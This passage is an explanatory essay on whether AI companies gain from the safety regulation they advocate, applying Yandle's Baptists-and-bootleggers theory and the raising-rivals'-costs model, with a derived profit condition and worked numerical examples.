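# Who gains from AI safety rules: Baptists-and-bootleggers coalitions and raising rivals' costs

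## What is a Baptists-and-bootleggers coalition, and why is AI safety said to have one?

In a Baptists-and-bootleggers coalition, some supporters of a regulation, called Baptists, want its stated public benefit, while others, called bootleggers, expect to make money from it. The American economist Bruce Yandle named the pattern in 1983 after supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, favoured them because they closed legal competitors for a day.

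In the autumn of 2026 critics applied this idea to the artificial intelligence industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities were advancing faster than safety work, and he asked governments to make Anthropic's competitors accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed with him in public (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. The timing gave the proposal some weight, because Democrats, whose leaders had joined the calls for AI legislation, were to take over both houses of Congress in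 January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

Many readers saw the essay as a sales pitch. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent called "frontier" "a word that sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". "Moat" is the debate's usual word for a lasting barrier that protects a company from competitors. The conservative site Hot Air, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), reprinted a joke title for the essay, "We Must Regulate My Competition". President Trump called fear of AI a hoax. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

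A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Frontier developers compete partly with open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. A pause-related rule stops or slows the training, internal use or release of frontier models, or sets conditions for continuing. Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a firm would need to stay in the market, and "regulatory capture" to mean regulation that officials make or run to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

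The dispute confuses whether a company would gain from a rule with whether the public needs it. Yandle's theory helps answer the first question much more than the second, though people often cite it as if it settled both.

### How Yandle came to the theory

In 1976 Yandle left his university for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed regulations that other agencies proposed. Yandle recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that officials kept choosing expensive ways to reach their goals, which he put down at the time to ignorance of economics. At petrochemical plants, for example, the government had ordered the same percentage cut in emissions at every stack. A target for the whole plant, with managers free to decide where to cut, would have brought the same reduction at much lower cost. He believed the country would save billions if economists could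 teach the regulators a little supply and demand.

His experience contradicted this view. Many of the regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and the people he heard from in the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules. Sometimes they feared that he and his colleagues would succeed in removing the rules. He returned to his university unable to explain what he had seen.

Yandle began his explanation by dropping the assumption that regulators try to keep society's costs low. He argued that, like most sensible people, they try to make things easier for themselves. They want to avoid mistakes, limit the work of enforcement, and not annoy legislators who have industries and workers to look after at home. A rule that treats every smokestack alike leaves few decisions to get wrong, is simple to monitor, and looks fair even where it isn't. Firms and unions want protection from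 competition, technological change and losses. A carefully written regulation can give them that protection while the public believes it is purely a public service.

Sunday closing laws satisfied everyone who had a say in them. Baptists got closed saloons, bootleggers got a day without legal competition, and regulators got a law that was easy to administer, since an inspector only had to check whether the door was locked. Bartenders and liquor stores lost the day's business.

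Yandle explained why moral campaigns attract such allies. Politicians need resources to win elections, and well-organised groups are good at supplying them. But a politician who simply moved income from bartenders to bootleggers could not justify this to voters. Yandle argued that such transfers succeed most often where there is an "overarching public concern", like alcohol, because the transfer can then be part of the "solution". He also concluded that a rule that came out of a costly political bargain has defenders on both sides, so economists who show that it is wasteful should not expect it to disappear.

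### What came before, and what later work changed

Economists suspected regulators of serving industry well before Yandle. The best-known statement of this view is George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which says that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). The New Indian Express makes the same point in its reply to the president, saying that industry leaders seek regulation all the time, though seldom the kind that would bankrupt them.

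*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) relates the idea to earlier theories of regulation. The old capture theory held that an interest group would take over the regulator, but Stigler's theory helped predict which group it would be. The usual explanation, which Dickinson takes from the economist Mancur Olson, is that a small group with a lot at stake will organise, while a large public whose members each have little at stake will not. In 1976 Sam Peltzman added that no group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance the demands on them and so serve at least part of the public interest. Yandle described his own contribution as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman about the role of moral argument. He argued that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough on its own to get a regulation passed, and that a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers has both.

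The retrospective also made a point that matters for AI, which is that bootleggers care about the details of a rule and often not at all about its principle. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle listed the details that should make an observer suspicious: a rule that prescribes a particular technology instead of a result, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing businesses, and special reviews for newcomers. His main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers whether or not it burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups celebrated, but miners of the cleaner western coal did not. Yandle added that bootleggers also benefit because the Baptists keep monitoring enforcement after the rule takes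 effect.

The AI debate tends to overlook a difference between frontier developers and the original bootleggers. Bootleggers were already breaking the liquor laws, so the Sunday law didn't restrict them, but a frontier developer that asks for rules on frontier developers would be subject to those rules. The closer parallel is another of Yandle's cases, the protection of the northern spotted owl in the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the same protection closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared, and the company's earnings for one quarter of 1992 rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million. Other factors also affect lumber prices, and one quarter's accounts can't isolate the effect of the owl's protection. But the case shows how a company can bear costs from a rule and still profit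 overall if the rule restricts the rest of the supply more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, which means gaining price, sales or market position by making competitors' costs rise by more than one's own.

Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, revisited the theory using her experience in government under several administrations. She found coalitions of this kind everywhere, but the moral arguments that win vary a great deal from one administration to the next. She also found that institutions can counteract the pressure as well as reinforce it, so capture is a tendency that procedural rules can check. Companies that favour less regulation in general, she observed, often fight to keep particular regulations. A company's general statements for or against regulation are therefore poor evidence of its interest in a given rule.

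### The forms a coalition can take

People who say "Baptists and bootleggers" may be alleging quite different things. At one end of the range is an open alliance between moral campaigners and companies. Yandle himself wrote in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* that the two groups "now sit together in the open" in the consultations and shared testing schemes through which governments were starting to regulate AI.

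The Sunday closing story describes a looser arrangement. The Baptists support the law loudly and the bootleggers support it quietly, but they never need to meet and neither owes the other anything. The charge of silent parallel support is the easiest to make, and hard to refute, because it needs no evidence of contact or payment. It also describes less shameful conduct, since a campaigner can't prevent a company from agreeing with her.

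A more serious accusation is that the Baptists are a funded front, meaning that bootleggers pay them to make the moral case. Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with part of the profits they expect, and his reading list included a 1990 article by J. F. Shogren on the optimal subsidy from bootleggers to Baptists. Supporting this accusation requires evidence of payments and some reason to think that the money changed what the recipients said. Critics of Anthropic point to financial and family ties between the company and groups that evaluate AI, which is a question about the lobbying record.

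In the last variant, the bootlegger makes the moral argument himself. Yandle saw this in climate politics in 1998, when American corn growers, whose ethanol subsidy was under attack in Congress, marked Earth Day by praising ethanol's effect on global warming. The subsidy survived. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, argues that Amodei is both the preacher and the bootlegger. This is the most common form of the charge against AI companies. It is also the form in which motive matters most to the accuser and is hardest to check, since the person would say the same thing whether or not he meant it.

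### The charge against AI companies

The accusation is older than Anthropic's essays. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government should create an agency to license powerful AI systems, with authority to withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for the free-market site Econlib, took this as an attempt to create a barrier to entry. They argued that OpenAI could keep its margins up either by continually improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by having the government reduce the number of companies allowed to compete. The cost of chips and staff already made entry difficult, they wrote, and regulatory capture would make it virtually impossible.

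That last step is questionable. If the cost of chips already keeps nearly everyone out, a licence adds little protection against small entrants, and its effect must fall on the few companies that can afford the chips. Yandle's article for Reason offers a better mechanism. A company that joins the licensing discussions early helps write the standards that the agency will later apply to everyone else, and it can base them on what it already does. He noted that Microsoft and Google quickly followed with their own requests for regulation. He also conceded that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but the theory works the same way if the bootlegger is sincere.

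In a widely read essay of June 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's roles to the AI safety debate. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened society. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He predicted that the bootleggers would get the law they wanted from a campaign the Baptists had started. Yandle's point about details gives this prediction some support. When a bill's definitions and exemptions are being worked out, companies can usually send more lawyers and engineers than campaigners can.

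Anthropic became the main target in 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, suggested on a podcast that May that the company was exaggerating legitimate concerns to serve an agenda. In October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring account, collects these remarks and his August 2026 attack on a proposed federal testing body. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would have to line up for tests, approval would take years as it does for drugs and aircraft, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

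The queue is the strongest part of this argument. No company can avoid the wait by being clever, and the delay hurts a company with a good product already on sale less than one that has yet to launch. But two of Sacks's predictions are in tension. If the rule lets China win, Anthropic loses along with everyone else in America, and it is hard to see what it has gained from regulatory capture. He could reply that the company would gain at home for some years before losing abroad, or that it misjudges its own interest, but either reply makes the scheme less sophisticated than he said it was.

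Among the critics of 2026, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, gives the fullest list of ways Amodei's company could gain, while granting that his intentions may be benevolent. Compliance would burden new companies more than rich ones. The real target might be open models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to companies that sell access to closed ones. Chinese developers of cheap open models would face both export controls and an international agreement. And frontier developers, which spend enormous sums on training because they are afraid of falling behind, could all spend less if nobody were allowed to race. This last mechanism works by lowering all of these developers' costs, not by raising anyone's, and they keep the savings. Of the four, it applies most directly to a slowdown itself.

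Anthropic's own framework of June 2026 weakens the claim about new companies, because it would exempt small start-ups. As The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes an argument that holds even with this exemption. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said that rules which apply only to frontier companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. On this view, the rules would harm a company that is small today but would reach the thresholds in three years, because it would then have to meet obligations that its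 established competitors had drafted.

Such a company can't lobby, because it may not exist yet. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, stresses this point. It says that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere, but that capture can happen anyway. Officials lack the technical knowledge to write rules for AI and must get it from the industry, where established companies are already politically organised. Those companies also have a strong motive to influence the rules. By R Street's account, leadership at the frontier has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. A firm in such a market earns little economic rent and would like to earn more. This seems the most careful version of the general charge, because it rests on incentives that outsiders can check rather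 than on judgements about sincerity. It is still an argument about what companies would want, and R Street does not work out who would pay what under a particular bill.

Dave Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, distrusts Amodei but agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thinks governments should act. In Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he objects that Amodei is asking for a slower race while winning it. In his newsletter, Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing on the stock market. He also thought the September proposals were too weak, because supervisors inside banks can be effective only when backed by serious penalties, and the evaluators Amodei proposed had no such backing. Sacks fears a regulator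 that would stop companies from releasing models for years, while Karpf fears one too weak to stop any company. Both complaints fit the idea of regulatory capture, but they can't both be true of the same rule, so the statement that "critics see regulatory capture" leaves unclear which rule they have in mind.

Outside the United States, the accusation was made with a country as the bootlegger. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the September plan as an attempt to hold back China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". In 1999, Yandle had similarly written that the European Union became a bootlegger when it insisted on climate terms that would be expensive for the United States.

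Accusing an AI company of acting as a bootlegger is different from accusing it of advertising. Critics made the second accusation when they dismissed Anthropic's earlier warnings as hype to stir up excitement, as the Associated Press noted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). A warning that a product is dangerously powerful may help a company sell it, or sell shares, but publicity alone would be enough for that. This motive gives the company no reason to want a law, and some reason not to want one.

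### Putting the charge to the test

Even if the critics are right that Anthropic would earn billions from the laws Amodei wants, that isn't evidence about whether an AI system can escape human control, just as a bootlegger's Sunday earnings aren't evidence about what drink does to families. A speaker's financial gain is a fair reason to check his claims against other people's evidence and to read the details of his bill carefully.

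The theory's second limit is that it fits almost any law, because almost any law benefits someone and has a moral argument attached. Yandle came close to saying this himself. He wrote that once someone has explained the theory, Baptists and bootleggers "seem to come out of the woodwork", and he added that political action always serves some interest group. If having both a beneficiary and a moral argument were enough to discredit a law, almost every law would be discredited, including the good ones, and the word "coalition" would no longer distinguish one law from another. The same test would also discredit the opponents of AI safety rules. Investors in AI start-ups gain when safety bills fail, and they too have moral arguments, about freedom, growth and the contest with China. Dudley's finding that the winning moral arguments change with the administration gives reason to expect such arguments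 on both sides.

A request for rules on competitors is also consistent with more than one motive. A company that sincerely wants to slow down would ask the government to bind everyone, because if it slowed down alone it would lose customers to faster rivals. A company that only wants an advantage would ask for the same thing in much the same words. Amodei's statement in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" fits either motive, though a critic would read it as an admission of self-interest. Il Foglio's observation that a self-imposed constraint benefits a company only if the state extends it to others also applies to both kinds of company. Their responses to the details of a rule would differ, because a sincere company should accept a version that takes away its lead, which a scheming company should oppose.

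Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial chunks of its commercial lead for its views. By then it had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker, a critic of the company, reports these facts along with Amodei's remark that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also notes that Google had released four new models since mid-October. Six weeks is a significant delay when competitors are so close. Yet a cynic can say Anthropic accepted the delay to help win a law worth far more to it, and could explain any larger sacrifice by assuming a larger expected gain. Since no evidence about motive could refute the accusation, it is sensible to stop arguing about motive.

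Some writers use the theory to skip the question of how dangerous AI is, and the complaint that it has become a slogan is fair in their case. The R Street Institute concludes that AI legislation invites capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks", and suggests that private standards and insurance may be preferable. It may well be right about capture, but the choice between private standards and public law depends a great deal on the magnitude of the risks. Customers can leave and insurers can raise premiums over a bad product, but a somewhat captured regulator might still be worth having if the worst case is a disaster that no insurer could pay for. Dickinson argues for leaving new technologies to the ordinary law of contracts, fraud and injury. Besides capture, his main reasons are that legislators know too little and that their rules become outdated. His case also depends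 on the size of the harm, since courts mostly act after it occurs. Deciding whether to regulate means weighing the harm from capture against the harm from not regulating, and calling a rule's supporters Baptists or bootleggers doesn't measure either.

Yandle's warning signs are still useful, and they can be checked in the text of a bill: whether it prescribes a method that one company already uses, whether it treats newcomers more harshly than established firms, and whether it exempts models already on the market. Beyond those signs, supporting the charge requires estimating how much each company gains from each rule, compared with what would have happened without it. Il Foglio calls the proposal for embedded evaluators "the classic model of raising rivals' costs". A rule that gave every frontier developer the same evaluators at the same expense would only remove a disadvantage that Anthropic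 had taken on voluntarily. The label would fit only if the evaluators were more expensive for OpenAI, Google or a later entrant than for Anthropic, or delayed them more.

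## When does a rule that raises everyone's costs still profit the leader?

A company gains from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the price of its product by more. This can happen when the rule most increases the costs of the competitors whose supply keeps the price down. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) presented a short model of this idea for antitrust economists. They mainly considered private conduct, such as persuading suppliers to refuse a competitor, but noted that product standards and other regulations can have the same effect. The model shows what a critic of AI safety rules would have to measure before saying that a particular company profits from a particular rule.

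### Why burdening rivals can work better than underselling them

Antitrust lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells below cost until its rivals close and then charges monopoly prices. But the large firm sells more units than its rivals, so it loses money faster than they do, and rivals who expect it to give up can wait. It recovers its losses only if they leave the market and nobody replaces them.

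Raising rivals' costs avoids these difficulties. A rival with higher costs quickly cuts its output, so the large firm can immediately raise its price or its market share. The large firm doesn't have to lose money first or have larger financial reserves than its rivals, and it can profit even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman added that a threat to raise rivals' costs is more believable than a threat to start a price war, because the large firm profits from the start and can often make the cost increase irreversible.

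Their example was a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". "Predator" is the economists' word for the firm that raises the costs, whatever the merits of the standard. Suppose a law requires every new car to have a kind of brake that one manufacturer already fits. Only its competitors would have to redesign their cars. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) extended the model to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, and said that a rule can make consumers better off and also enrich some producers.

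In his 1990 article *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, the economist Donald Boudreaux doubted that the strategy would work in practice, because rivals would respond. If one juice company tried to buy up all the best oranges, the growers would have every reason to tell its competitors, who would start bidding too, and nobody would end up with an advantage. Krattenmaker and Salop had partly answered this in *Exclusion and Antitrust* in 1987, arguing that a rival who must pay extra to keep its supplies still has higher costs. Boudreaux's objection is also weaker against a law than against a private contract. A competitor can outbid someone for oranges, but once a legislature has passed a standard, the competitor has to meet it or leave the market. Its best chance to respond is to lobby against the bill before it passes.

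### Deriving the condition

The model has one large firm and many small rivals, all selling the same product at the same price. Each rival is too small to affect the price and takes it as given. The large firm, which economists call the dominant firm and which is the leader here, knows that its own decisions move the price. The model uses these symbols:

- p is the price, and x is the leader's output.
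- a is the strictness of the rule.
- D(p) is the total quantity that customers buy at price p.
- S(p, a) is the quantity that the rivals together supply at that price under that rule.
- C(x, a) is the leader's total cost.

The leader sells to the customers whom the rivals don't supply, so its output is x = D(p) − S(p, a). It picks the price that maximizes its profit, px − C(x, a). A stricter rule may raise the leader's own costs, but it also makes the rivals supply less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the leader.

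One way to compare the two effects is to hold the leader's output at its old level and work out how far the price rises. If the leader would earn more at that output than it did before the rule, the rule is profitable, because the leader will change its output only if doing so earns it even more. Scheffman and the economist Richard Higgins noted in a later review, *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, that this test can miss some profitable rules, because a large firm may not gain at its old output but still gain at a different one.

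Each small rival produces until its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals the price. If the rule raises the rivals' marginal cost by ΔMC and the price rises by a smaller amount, Δp, selling becomes less attractive by ΔMC − Δp. The rivals then cut their supply by s(ΔMC − Δp) units, where s is the number of units they cut for each dollar of that difference.

Customers also buy less when the price goes up. Let d be the number of units by which their purchases fall for each extra dollar, so that they buy dΔp fewer units in all. Since the leader's output hasn't changed, the fall in purchases must equal the fall in the rivals' supply:

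dΔp = s(ΔMC − Δp)

Solving for the change in price gives

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + d/s)

Economists usually describe such responses as percentages, called elasticities, because these don't depend on the units of measurement. Let ε be the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent, and ε_s the percentage by which the rivals' supply grows when the price rises by one per cent. Let σ be the leader's share of the market, so that the rivals' share is 1 − σ. If total sales are Q, then d = εQ/p and s = ε_s(1 − σ)Q/p. Dividing one by the other removes Q and p, and the price rise becomes

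Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s))

The leader's profit is its output multiplied by the gap between the price and its average cost, which is its total cost divided by its output. With output unchanged, profit grows if the price rises by more than the average cost. Writing ΔAC for the rise in the leader's average cost, the condition is

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s)

The formula is exact for small changes and approximate for large ones. Its right-hand side is never less than one, so the leader can't gain unless the rule raises the rivals' marginal cost by more than it raises the leader's average cost. A ten-cent fee on every unit sold would therefore not profit the leader in this model, however large it was.

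The elasticities determine how much more than the leader the rivals must pay for the rule to profit the leader. If customers would give up the product at the slightest price increase, ε is very large, the price can hardly move, and raising the rivals' costs gains the leader almost nothing. The price rises by the rivals' full extra cost when ε is zero, meaning customers would buy the same amount at any price. The rivals' flexibility has the opposite effect, because when they can easily change how much they produce, ε_s is large and the price follows their costs closely. Scheffman recalled in the review that it seems obvious in retrospect that a firm can profit from a strategy that raises its own costs, but that he and Salop needed several months to get the first results.

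### The condition in numbers

Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the market (σ = 0.4), and that when the price rises by one per cent, customers buy one per cent less (ε = 1) and the rivals supply two per cent more (ε_s = 2). Then (1 − σ)ε_s is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the right-hand side of the condition is 1 + 1/1.2, or about 1.83. The leader profits only if the rule raises the rivals' marginal cost by more than about 1.83 times as much as it raises the leader's average cost.

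If a rule adds $0.60 to the rivals' cost of producing each additional unit, the price rises by 0.60/1.83, or about $0.33. The leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If complying costs it $0.20 a unit, it makes about $0.13 more on each unit it was already selling.

If customers are more willing to do without the product, so that ε = 3, and nothing else changes, the right-hand side becomes 1 + 3/1.2 = 3.5. The same $0.60 burden then raises the price by only about $0.17, so the leader, which spends $0.20 a unit on compliance, loses about three cents on each. The rule and the compliance costs are the same in both cases, so knowing what each company would pay is not enough to tell who gains.

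| Case | Rise in price when rivals' marginal cost rises by $0.60 | How many times the leader's own cost rise the rivals' must exceed | Leader's change in profit per unit if its own cost rises by $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: σ = 0.4, ε = 1, ε_s = 2 | $0.33 | 1.83 | +$0.13 |
| More responsive customers: ε = 3 | $0.17 | 3.5 | −$0.03 |
| Larger leader: σ = 0.8 | $0.17 | 3.5 | −$0.03 |
| Starting case, but half the rivals' supply is exempt | $0.16 | 3.67 | −$0.04 |

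When the leader has 80 per cent of the market, as in the third row, its rivals supply little, so their costs have less influence on the price. This may be surprising, since critics often assume that the largest company has the most to gain. A large firm does, however, collect the higher price on more units, as Krattenmaker and Salop pointed out. With the starting case's elasticities and a rule that costs the leader nothing, the leader's total gain is greatest at a market share of about 63 per cent.

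The last row uses a slightly extended formula for a rule that covers only half of the rivals' supply. The exempt rivals expand as the price rises, which limits the increase to about $0.16. They also receive the whole increase without bearing the rule's cost, so they gain more per unit than the leader. An exemption for small companies therefore reduces what a leader can gain from a rule, provided the exempt companies can grow. If they lose the exemption at a certain size, those close to the limit may choose not to expand, and so do less to hold down the price.

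### Fixed and marginal costs

A fixed cost, such as the fee for an annual audit, is the same however much a firm produces. A marginal cost, such as a charge on every unit sold, is added with each unit, so the total grows with output. The 1984 paper explains why the two affect competitors very differently.

Suppose three producers make the same good at costs of $4, $6 and $9 a unit. Each can make only a limited quantity and customers need the output of all three, so the price must be at least $9 to keep the most expensive producer in the market. If a rule adds $1 a unit to that producer's costs, the price rises to $10. The other two earn an extra dollar a unit, and the burdened producer still covers its costs. If the rule adds the dollar to the $6 producer's costs instead, the price stays at $9, so that producer earns a dollar less a unit and nobody else gains. Salop and colleagues concluded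 that a rule helps a firm only when it raises the cost of the supply that sets the price. They also pointed out that the burdened rivals may lose very little, as with the $9 producer here.

A purely fixed cost doesn't raise the price in this way. After paying for its annual audit, a company still finds it worthwhile to sell the same units at the same price. In the formula, ΔMC is zero, so Δp is zero too, and the leader pays for its own audit without getting a higher price in return.

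A fixed compliance cost, such as an audit, benefits a large company only if it makes a rival leave or discourages a new one from entering. This weakens the common argument that large companies like compliance costs because they can spread them over more sales. A $10 million audit comes to ten cents a unit for a company that sells 100 million units and a dollar a unit for one that sells ten million, but the small company's higher average cost doesn't help the large one while the small company goes on selling as much as before. Fixed costs can discourage entry because a potential entrant has to expect to cover all its costs before it starts, which is why Salop and colleagues treated entrants' average costs as marginal costs in their analysis.

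In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) examined the case in which a firm leaves the market. They observed that the costs of complying with regulation typically don't depend on output, so fixed costs deserve more attention than economists had given them. In their model, a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more.

In a simple example, two identical companies each earn $1.11 billion a year before fixed costs, and either would earn $2.5 billion as a monopolist. These proportions come from a standard textbook model with two competitors. The companies have no fixed costs until a new rule imposes $1.2 billion a year on each. If both stay, each loses $90 million a year. If one leaves, the other earns $1.3 billion after paying for compliance, which is more than it earned before the rule. The survivor would be better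 off at any compliance cost below $1.39 billion, the difference between the $2.5 billion a monopolist earns and the $1.11 billion each of two competitors earns.

The weak point is the assumption about which company leaves, since each would prefer the other to go. Hviid and Olczak reply that the company which sought the higher cost has shown that it intends to stay, because it would make no sense to seek the cost and then quit. Its rivals draw that conclusion and one of them leaves. This is plausible when a single firm is visibly responsible for the rule, but less so when several large companies support the same bill, or when a rival's investors are willing to cover losses for years in the hope of a bigger market later. Hviid and Olczak also assume that a company escapes the fixed cost by closing, but closing wouldn't recover money it had already spent.

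Their result also bears on President Trump's question about ruinous regulation. A company may ask for a rule that would ruin it if all its competitors stayed in the market, because it expects some of them to leave. Hviid and Olczak warned officials that firms that seem to argue against their own narrow interests may be trying to reduce the number of competitors. They also found that the company driven out can be the more efficient one, as long as its advantage isn't too large.

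Lobbying gives a further reason to expect the burden to fall on newcomers. Salop and colleagues compared it to an auction in which a firm that wants a rule may have to outspend the firms that would lose from it. An established company has already paid for its factories and earns a good return on them, so it will spend heavily to defeat a rule that would idle them. A company that hasn't yet entered has much less to lose. But an extra unit of output would lower the leader's price by the same amount whether it came from an entrant or an established rival, so keeping out entrants is a "better buy". On this reasoning, a profit-seeking firm would prefer to burden future companies even if they could lobby as well as established ones.

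The 1984 paper also offers a way to rule out one motive for supporting a rule. If the rule couldn't plausibly raise its supporters' profits by raising their rivals' costs, an observer can reject that as the reason they wanted it. Salop and colleagues acknowledged that economists had done very little to test this explanation or the alternative, that such rules correct market failures.

### What the theory can't settle

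Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that even when the leader gains, the price, the rivals' profits and total welfare could each go up or down. Welfare here means the combined gains of buyers and sellers, mostly within one market, and doesn't include the benefit of accidents that a safety rule might prevent.

A rule that raises rivals' costs can increase the leader's profit while lowering the price customers pay. Suppose customers buy 11 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The leader produces at no cost, and its rivals sell exactly one unit whatever the price. The leader's most profitable price is $5, which earns it $25. Then a rule raises the rivals' costs so that they offer only 0.3 units plus a tenth of a unit for each dollar of the price, up to their old limit of one unit. At $5 they now sell 0.8 units, which leaves more customers for the leader.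 But they also offer more as the price rises, so the leader loses customers faster when it charges more. Its most profitable price therefore falls to about $4.86, and its profit rises to about $26.

The rivals can gain as well if the price rises enough, because they earn more on each unit even if they sell fewer. Total welfare can increase when the rule moves production from high-cost rivals to a leader with lower costs. Salop and Scheffman gave an example in which the price doesn't change and welfare improves for this reason. They also found that welfare in the market must fall if the leader doesn't increase its output.

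Because of this uncertainty, evidence that a rule raises rivals' costs is only half of a competition case against it. Krattenmaker and Salop proposed asking first whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether this gives the firm power over the price. Competitors who escape the burden can prevent the firm from gaining that power, as can imports or substitutes. A leader may also harm customers by keeping a price from falling, even if the price never rises. The R Street Institute described a steep fall in AI prices, so if a rule protected the leaders, the only visible effect might be a slower decline. An investigator would then have to estimate how fast prices would have fallen without the rule.

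A more serious problem is that ordinary competition also burdens rivals. A firm that improves its product forces the others to spend money on catching up. About twenty years after the original paper, Scheffman and Higgins wrote that the theory gives no guidance for telling this apart from harmful exclusion. In the 1970s and early 1980s the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition agency, brought several large cases over conduct that burdened rivals, including one that accused breakfast-cereal makers of crowding out newcomers with too many brands. By Scheffman and Higgins's account, the government did not win the cases of this kind that went to judgment, and judges typically found the conduct wasn't anticompetitive.

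Boudreaux gives an example of how hard it can be to tell predation from ordinary competition. When Folgers coffee threatened Maxwell House in the eastern United States, Maxwell House's owner responded with coupons, new advertisements, a new brand and free teddy bears. Two members of the agency's staff described this as predatory. Boudreaux replied that customers could have ignored the teddy bears and bought Folgers, and that the campaign could hurt Folgers only by pleasing them. His defence doesn't apply to regulation, because customers can't turn down a legal standard as they can a coupon. An investigator has to decide instead whether a regulation's public benefit justifies the burden on rivals, and the model provides no way to decide that.

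Scheffman had learned to distrust elegant applications of the theory before he published it. In 1980, in the Exxon case, the agency was investigating the eight largest American oil companies, which had about half of the market. It suspected them of buying too much crude oil to raise the wholesale price of gasoline, while squeezing the margins of independent wholesalers and retailers. Scheffman's job was to find an economic theory that would support the accusation, and this work led to the model. The oil companies' documents contained many worries about the independents and hints of plans to shut them out. But the data showed that the independents were growing and gaining market share, in good part because the big companies were selling them more and more of their surplus gasoline.

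He concluded that an investigator should check the basic facts first. The documents alone would have made a damning story, and anyone who reads AI executives' essays for signs of a scheme is relying on the same kind of evidence. The growth of the independents wasn't conclusive either, because the review concedes that the victims of a cost-raising strategy can, in theory, grow. The theory is therefore hard to refute from sales figures alone, so a critic who uses it should be ready to say what evidence would count against the accusation.

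Scheffman and Higgins saw no convincing evidence that harmful cost-raising had been a significant problem historically, except where it involved the government. They thought antitrust officials should pay more attention to firms that misuse legal or governmental processes to exclude competitors. Critics of AI companies are therefore applying the theory in the area where Scheffman, its co-author, found it most useful. But they still have to show misuse, which takes more than showing that a company supported a law that also burdens its competitors.

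### Where companies compete by building better models

In Salop and Scheffman's model, firms sell identical goods and compete on price. AI developers also compete on price, but much of their competition is over who has the best AI model, so several of Salop and Scheffman's assumptions fit the AI industry badly.

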